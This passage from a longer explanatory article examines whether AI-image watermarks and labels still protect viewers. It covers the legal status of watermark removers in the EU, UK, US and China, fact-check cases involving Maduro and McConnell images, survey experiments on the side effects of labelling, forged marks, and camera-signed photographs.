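The EU's AI Act does not ban making or selling removers. Edwards concludes that Meyer did not breach it, because the marking duty applies only to providers of AI systems. Signatories to the code promise not to sell, promote or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks. The promise covers both watermarks and metadata, but it binds only companies that have signed, and few people who make a living from removers are likely to sign.

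Providers of some removers may nevertheless have to mark their tools' output. Dmitri Roussinov of the University of Strathclyde argued this about the Claude tools, The Next Web reported, because a tool that uses AI to regenerate text may legally count as a generator. Article 50 does cover systems that manipulate existing content. A seller who complied would be replacing one AI mark with another, which would defeat the purpose of the product.

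A system is exempt from the marking requirement if it doesn't substantially alter its input or the input's meaning, or if it only helps with standard editing. The European Commission treats spelling corrections, compression and noise reduction as exempt, but requires marking for rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning of a text beyond minor corrections. A tool that rewrites whole paragraphs to disrupt a watermark comes close to that description, although its developer could argue that the meaning stays the same.

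The seller of a tool that removes watermarks from images has a better defence. Regeneration may replace every pixel, but if it works well the scene looks the same, and the seller can compare this to noise reduction. Erasing a visible "AI-generated" label is harder to defend. The Commission requires marking when removing an object changes what a picture means, and without the label viewers may take an invented scene for a photograph. Roussinov's argument doesn't apply to a program that only deletes metadata, because no AI is involved.

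The fines might not deter a small seller either. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, so a remover business with a turnover of €200,000 would risk at most €6,000. An order to take the product off the EU market would probably do the business more harm.

Hacking laws could also apply, but this is unlikely. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make or sell tools for offences such as breaking into computers. Edwards thinks a remover probably isn't a hacking tool, and points out that ordinary text editors strip metadata too. The offence also requires intent, and prosecutors must consider the public interest. Meyer says he is protesting against a bad technique. Edwards thinks that whether prosecutors believed such a claim would probably depend on whether the developer was making money.

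US copyright law restricts the sale of tools designed to defeat technology that controls access to a work or protects the owner's rights in it. An AI watermark doesn't stop anyone from opening or copying a picture, so this rule is a poor fit for watermark removers. California's Act has no criminal provisions for individual developers, according to Edwards.

### China's campaign

China has done the most to enforce its rules, but the published figures mainly concern unlabelled content. In February, TechNode (2026) reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI material. The OECD's early May summary, *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), gives a much higher account total but doesn't mention removal tools.

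On 30 April 2026 China's internet regulator opened a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, harm to children and low-quality "digital swill" among the campaign's targets. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reports that the first phase dealt with problems at the source, including weak labelling. The regulator also named tutorials on removing AI labels and the supply of removal tools as priorities. Xiong reported in late June that the authorities had already acted against some tutorial authors and sellers, but gave no names, numbers or penalties.

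OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), dated 1 September, around when the campaign was due to end, says that the authorities removed or penalised more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. These totals cover many kinds of content, from impersonation to violent material. Some of the apps may have been watermark removers, but the total doesn't show how many. Both OECD entries are AI-generated summaries, so they are a weak basis for precise comparisons.

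### Proving a case

Enforcing a ban on malicious removal requires evidence of intent. A missing mark is poor evidence, since taking a screenshot or uploading an image can delete its metadata unintentionally. A forensic trace may show that an image was processed, but not why. Purchase records would be better evidence. Edwards expects consumer protection authorities and copyright lawyers to treat the use of a remover as "quite a smoking gun". This would make removers risky for a business that might later have to hand over its financial records, but much less risky for an anonymous buyer who pays one yuan for a tool.

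Sellers' own advertising often provides evidence against them. Chen told Xiong that advertising a tool with phrases such as "remove AI", "anti-detection" or "pass review" takes it clearly beyond ordinary photo software and shows bad intent. Some sellers already call their products retouching tools to avoid this. But customers search for those phrases to find removers, so a seller who hides a tool's purpose well enough to satisfy a court may also make it harder for buyers to find.

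General-purpose software is harder to regulate because cropping, converting a file and taking a screenshot can all remove a mark, and no legislator could sensibly ban them. Both China's measures and the EU code therefore define the tools they cover by purpose rather than capability. This excludes general image models, although users got one of Google's to erase stock-photo marks in 2025 by asking it to. A ban on dedicated removers would do little to stop a determined user from removing visible marks and metadata, since ordinary software can do the same job. It could do more against attacks on invisible watermarks, which usually require specialised code.

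Much of that software is public, however. Researchers publish attacks so that others can test and improve watermarks, and the EU code encourages signatories to join this testing. A ban broad enough to cover every working attack would also cover this research. Removing a project from GitHub wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded. A developer who gives the program away has no sales to stop and may have no turnover on which to calculate a fine.

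Laws are also harder to enforce against sellers in another country. China can pressure the domestic marketplaces and app stores where its sellers advertise, and Chen says marketplaces should take the listings down, but China has less power over a website abroad. The AI Act can apply to a foreign provider if people in the EU use its system's output, but an EU regulator would first have to show that the remover was an AI system with a duty to mark, then find its owner and collect the fine. App stores and payment companies are easier to find than the sellers, but Article 50 doesn't require them to stop dealing with removers.

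## How much protection marking still gives

A mark on an AI image prevents harm only if four steps succeed. The generator has to add the mark, the mark has to survive until the image reaches its audience, somebody has to check for it, and the result has to change what people believe or do. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, marking would help with 41% of fakes. In practice the steps aren't independent, because they depend partly on who posts the image and how much effort that person makes.

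### Careless sharers, attention seekers and determined deceivers

Many people who spread fake images don't try to hide their origin. In June 2026, posts on X, Facebook and Threads used a picture of a voter at a ballot box as evidence of fraud in California. The picture still had Google's Gemini logo in the bottom right corner. When the US fact-checking site PolitiFact uploaded it to Gemini, the chatbot flagged it as made or edited with Google's AI. In March, PolitiFact had seen the same logo on images of American soldiers supposedly captured by Iran.

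In these cases the generator had added marks and they had survived. The people sharing the pictures hadn't noticed the logo, didn't know what it meant or didn't care. A stronger watermark wouldn't help with careless sharers, because they don't check for one. A platform label could help, since the platform does the checking for them, but audits suggest that social media platforms don't label most realistic fakes.

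Professionals can be careless too. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, reported in March that several Taiwanese news outlets had published an AI image of Nicolás Maduro, the ousted Venezuelan leader, alone in a cell. The image still carried SynthID, and a Colombian fact-checking site had debunked it two months earlier. Either the newsrooms hadn't seen the debunking or it hadn't changed what they did.

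People who post for money or attention have a reason to remove a visible mark but less reason to go further. In January, Ian Weber, a self-described AI video art enthusiast in Spain, used Google's image generator to make a fake photo of Maduro's arrest. According to an AFP interview in Malay Mail (2026), Weber asked for a grainy picture, cropped out the Gemini logo and posted it within 20 minutes of President Trump's announcement of the capture. He had fewer than 100 followers and said he never expected the image to spread as it did.

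Cropping left the invisible watermark in place. AFP fact-checkers reported finding SynthID in what many posts called the first image of Maduro in custody (RNZ, 2026). By then, fake and misleading posts about the capture had millions of views in total. One account that regularly posts AI content boasted of 7.6 million Facebook views for a single fake, according to AAP's *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*.

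For attention seekers, then, the check often works but comes too late. They have already had the views, so a fact-check the next day does them little harm. A label added at upload would hurt them more, because viewers would see it with the picture.

People determined to deceive can defeat the first two steps by stripping the marks or using a generator that never adds any. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run on the user's own computer, where no company can enforce marking. No law can recall the copies people already have. A stronger watermark on Google's images has no effect on pictures made with these models.

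Some harms also continue even when every step succeeds. The University of Waterloo's announcement of UnMarker, a program for removing watermarks, lists non-consensual pornography among the dangers of deepfakes. Such a picture can humiliate the person it shows even when a label tells viewers it is fake.

### Whether a removable mark is worth having

Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, who developed UnMarker, think watermarks offer no defence against deepfakes. Kassis argues in the University of Waterloo announcement that "If we can figure this out, so can malicious actors." The argument is strongest for something like a political smear, which needs only one convincing picture. If the watermark can be removed from that picture, it doesn't help that it survives on a million others. One skilled person can also turn an attack into a website that anyone can use.

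The conclusion goes further than the evidence, though. UnMarker succeeded somewhat more than half the time. Later methods did better in tests, but people don't necessarily use them; whoever made the California picture didn't crop out the logo. "No defence" is about right for determined deceivers but wrong for the other two groups.

The forensics expert Hany Farid and the security trainer Rachel Tobac agree that removal is easy but want companies to keep marking images. Tobac told 404 Media that signed metadata would still work against "less persistent AI slop generators" and called watermarks "the bare minimum". Marks are easy to add, and investigators don't have to analyse by hand the fakes that keep them. Snopes, another US fact-checking site, says SynthID appears in practically all its stories debunking fake images, though it advises against relying on SynthID alone. That record somewhat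 overstates the watermark's usefulness, because fakes that carry one are the easiest to debunk and so probably make up a larger share of published fact-checks than of all fakes.

The main objection to relying on this minimum is Farid's, who told 404 Media that somebody would sooner or later release a model without such safeguards. If only careful companies mark their output, people with something to hide will use other companies' models. Tobac says social media companies must also detect AI content at upload and hire large teams to limit scams. That would help with unmarked clips, such as the viral train proposal on TikTok, but it would shift much of the work to companies that Tobac expects to act only after the accounts posting such clips have made their money.

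### What the absence of a mark is worth

A weak mark may not be worth adding, because viewers who get used to marks may start to treat a picture without one as real. The fewer AI images keep their marks, the less reasonable that assumption is.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the images in a feed are AI-made, 60% of those keep a readable mark, and no genuine image has one. Of 1,000 images, 200 are AI-made, and 80 of those have no mark. The 800 genuine images have none either, so the probability that an unmarked image is AI-made is 80/880, or about 9%. If only 30% of the AI-made images keep their marks, the probability rises to 140/940, or about 15%.

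In general, if a is the share of images that are AI-made and k is the share of those that keep a mark,

P(AI-made, given no mark) = a(1 − k) / [a(1 − k) + (1 − a)]

The table adds a case in which half of the images are AI-made, as might be true of suspicious pictures sent to a fact-checker.

| Share of AI images that keep a mark | Unmarked image is AI-made, if 20% of all images are | Unmarked image is AI-made, if 50% of all images are |
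|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 9% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 0% | 20% | 50% |

The bottom row applies to anyone who always strips marks. When a picture comes from such a person, the lack of a mark doesn't help viewers judge whether it is real. Viewers may mistakenly apply the average for the whole feed to a picture from someone who had every reason to strip the mark. An unmarked picture of a neighbour's dog is probably real, but for an unmarked picture of a politician taking a bribe, a better guide is how often people who fake such pictures leave the marks in.

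### The two McConnell pictures

Two pictures of US senator Mitch McConnell, released five days apart, show that marks are much better for exposing a fake than for proving that a real photograph is genuine. McConnell went into hospital on 14 June 2026 and was then largely out of public view. On 7 July an X account posted an image that appeared to show him on life support. Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in the image the next day, even though people had been sharing it as screenshots on Reddit and X, according to TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

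In the Lead Stories fact-check *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, Payne (2026) used OpenAI's checker to trace the image to OpenAI's tools. Payne also pointed out tangled tubes, waxy skin and warped machines. If someone had made the same picture in April, before OpenAI adopted SynthID, the first screenshot would probably have removed its only machine-readable mark, leaving Payne with only the visual flaws as evidence.

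TNW called this SynthID's first high-profile success, although AFP had used it on the Maduro image six months earlier. The fact-check came quickly, within about a day, but nobody seems to have measured how many people who saw the fake also saw the correction.

On 12 July McConnell's office released a genuine photograph of him beside his wife, Elaine Chao, holding a newspaper. The activist Laura Loomer and others said parts of it looked AI-generated, and X's chatbot Grok dated it to 2023. The PolitiFact article *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026) describes running the photo through Google's and OpenAI's checkers. Neither found a mark, but that couldn't prove the photo was real.

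PolitiFact therefore turned to forensic experts. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University analysed the pixels, and Farid's team examined the faces, lighting and shading. Neither found signs of AI. The most useful evidence was that the newspaper matched The Washington Post's sports page for that day.

A "close-up" of the newspaper with garbled text then circulated as proof that the real photo was fake. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, also for Lead Stories, found that an AI tool had generated the letters. Zooming in on the original only enlarges the blurred print.

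LeeYouk's *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes the wider problem of the liar's dividend, in which anyone can dismiss an inconvenient photograph as AI-made once people know that AI can fabricate pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found similar doubt when nobody had disputed the photograph. They showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a press agency photograph or a matching AI image, and many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-made. Labels did little to correct this mistake. Participants who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or to rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was real.

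### When only the invisible mark remains

Google now makes Gemini's visible mark optional but always keeps SynthID, and the McConnell and Maduro cases are the best argument for that choice. Weber removed the logo just by cropping the picture, but SynthID survived both the cropping and the screenshots. Anyone who doubts a picture can also ask Gemini to check it, as Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains.

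People check only the pictures they already doubt. A visible logo also reaches someone who suspects nothing and is about to share the picture. The logo on the California picture evidently didn't stop everyone from sharing it, but there is no count of the people who noticed it and decided not to. The mix-ups that Schenk found in Gemini's checks seem to happen because the chatbot repeats its result for the first file in a conversation. Google's separate detector website should avoid this fault.

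Removing the logo mainly reduces protection against careless sharing, because people who intend to deceive would have cropped it out anyway. An invisible mark would be an adequate replacement if platforms read it automatically and told their users that the image was AI-generated.

### Whether labels raise trust in unlabelled images

Some critics think marking could leave people worse off than no marking. Ziv worries about false confidence in content marked as genuine. An undated article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that watermarking laws could increase trust in deepfakes that lack the mark, because open-source generators are common and images are hard to trace.

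Psychologists had already found a similar effect with fact-checks. When a platform puts warnings on some false headlines, readers find the unmarked headlines more believable. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested AI labels on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each user saw 12 posts, half with AI images and half with news photographs of real events. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label that read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had happened, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0 to 1.

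A label lowered the rating of an AI image by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations, and the label's wording made no detectable difference. Seeing labels on some images raised the ratings of the unlabelled ones by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations. This side effect was only about a fifth as large as the intended effect.

Ratings of the genuine photographs rose by 0.024, while those of the unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, a change small enough to be chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to firmly establish the difference between the two increases.

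Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many AI images platforms must label before labelling does more good than harm. If each labelled AI image loses 0.091 in perceived authenticity and each unlabelled one gains 0.011, labels reduce average belief in AI images once platforms label more than about 11% of them. With the larger overall gain of 0.019, the break-even point is about 17%. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on a third of the realistic fakes they identified, which is well above both thresholds.

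The estimate assumes that the gain stays the same however many images carry labels. It also counts every image equally, so a damaging fake with its watermark removed counts the same as a harmless labelled picture. On this evidence, false confidence is a reason to word labels carefully and state that coverage is incomplete, but not a good reason to stop labelling.

The abstract of *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from a larger sample of 11,044 people across two survey experiments on political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

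### When a real photograph has a false caption

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* found more troubling side effects because its experiment varied the image's origin independently of the claim's truth. Each of the 1,354 participants, who were from the United States and the EU, saw 24 social media posts. Half the posts had human-made images and half had AI images, and within each half, true and false claims were equally common. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on every AI image, and the last group saw a set in which a third of the images were wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled.

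Participants used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether the claim was true. They correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. About one in six of those who would otherwise have believed the claim therefore rejected it because of the label. But people in the groups with labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs.

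Overall, people in those groups were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. A standard measure, on which 0 means guessing, fell from 0.47 to 0.41. The drop was barely statistically significant, and half of the posts had AI images, which is probably more than in most feeds. Still, there was no sign that labels made people think harder about whether the claims were true.

This is consistent with the German experiment, where every genuine photograph showed a real event, so extra trust in the unlabelled pictures was mostly correct. Here, half of the human-made pictures came with false claims, and extra trust made people more likely to believe those claims. Even if every AI image were marked, an old war photograph passed off as yesterday's news would have no AI mark, and that absence could make it slightly more convincing.

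Participants in the group with labeling errors still used the labels on AI images to judge what was true. Even in the group where every label was correct, 67% thought they had noticed unlabeled AI images. Still, 76% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

Labels that change people's beliefs may not affect their behaviour. In the research that LeeYouk reviews, labels stating only that AI made an image reduced belief in misleading posts but hardly affected whether people meant to engage with them. Warnings about potential harm did more to discourage sharing. Results for text are similar. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with a representative British sample, found limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which policy messages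 moved the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 percentage points. The messages were just as persuasive with an AI label, even though most participants believed the label.

### Forged marks

So far, positive results have been more dependable than negative ones. If the detector finds a mark, the picture is almost certainly AI-made. Forgery threatens this, because anyone who can put a false mark on a genuine photograph can then invite others to check it and see it flagged as AI-made.

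In 2023 a team led by the computer scientist Soheil Feizi removed a conspicuous type of watermark and put convincing copies of it on real images. Feizi told Tech Brew (2023) that an unreliable watermark gives "zero information" about whether an image is AI-made.

That is true only in an extreme case. Suppose half of 100 disputed pictures are AI-made, and 30 of those 50 keep their marks. If forgers put false marks on 5 of the 50 genuine pictures, a marked picture is still AI-made with probability 30/35, or 86%. With 15 forgeries, the probability falls to 67%. A mark becomes worthless only at 30 forgeries, when it is as common on genuine pictures as on AI-made ones. Even with 5 forgeries, though, the owners of those 5 genuine pictures could have their work mistaken for AI-made images.

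Watermarks that put the same pattern on every picture are the easiest to forge. *MetaSeal* (2025) proposes using cryptography to tie a watermark to the image's content, so that a mark copied onto another picture wouldn't match it. Someone can also change part of a correctly marked AI image, such as a face, leaving a mark that points to a company whose generator didn't make the altered part. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) proposes a watermark meant to distinguish such tampering from forgery and removal.

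*Reject and Report* (2026) shows that existing schemes are still weak against forgeries in which an attacker uses a marked image to generate a new picture with the same hidden pattern. One scheme accepted up to 46% of these forgeries as the work of the company whose mark was copied. Its detector couldn't distinguish the forgeries it rejected from ordinary unmarked pictures, so the company wouldn't learn that anyone had tried. A method for flagging the attempts caught only 20% to 24% of them, and it wrongly flagged at least 97% of genuinely marked images after blurring. The paper argues that a detector should report forgeries as well as reject them, because the company suffers the damage and is the only one able to act.

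Someone may be able to falsely claim that a genuine photograph is AI-generated without forging a watermark, because retouching a copy with AI can give the copy an authentic one. Comparing the copy with the earliest version of the photo can resolve the question, as it did with the invented newspaper text in the McConnell case.

### Signing genuine photographs

Signing real pictures at the moment of capture would reverse the incentives, because someone with a genuine photograph wants to keep its signature, while someone with a fake wants to remove its AI mark. Deleting the signature would only leave an ordinary unsigned photograph. To pass off a fake as signed, a deceiver would have to steal a key or hack or trick a camera, all of which are harder than taking a screenshot.

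This would have been useful for the McConnell photo. Stamm told McCullough that there is no ironclad way to verify when a photo was taken after it has been sent online, because sending it can change the metadata. A camera with Content Credentials could have signed the date along with the image. If McConnell's office had put the original file on its website, anyone could have checked the claim that the picture came from 2023. Committed sceptics might still not have been convinced, but a valid signature would have been harder to dismiss than a blurry newspaper.

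Labels for genuine images might also reduce the misplaced trust in unlabelled ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on headlines in which adding "Verified" labels alongside the warnings removed the implied truth effect. Because approval had its own label, readers no longer took the absence of a warning as approval. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice on some videos with the right metadata. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* recommends exploring such certification, partly because its participants tended to err by doubting true claims.

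However, the EFF, a digital rights group, points out that most cameras will never produce this metadata, so its absence can't show that a photograph is fake. If cameras had signed 5% of the 800 genuine images in the illustrative feed of 1,000, an unsigned image would have a 21% chance (200/960) of being AI-made, almost the same as the 20% for the whole feed. A missing signature is therefore even less informative than a missing AI mark, and platforms that delete metadata would make it less informative still.

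Ziv's warning about false confidence applies most strongly here. A signature can show that a specific camera recorded a file, but the camera may have been pointed at a screen showing a fake, and a genuine picture can have a false caption. A wrong "genuine" label would probably mislead people more than a missing AI label, because it gives them a reason to believe the picture.

Signing can also endanger people who record wrongdoing. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a documentary filmmaker who records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to give it to reporters anonymously. A signed record of the device, time and place could identify her. She could remove that record before sending the footage, and a news organisation could then verify the footage and sign it in its own name. But if editors and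 viewers came to expect a signature from the original camera, removing the record to protect herself would make her footage look suspect.
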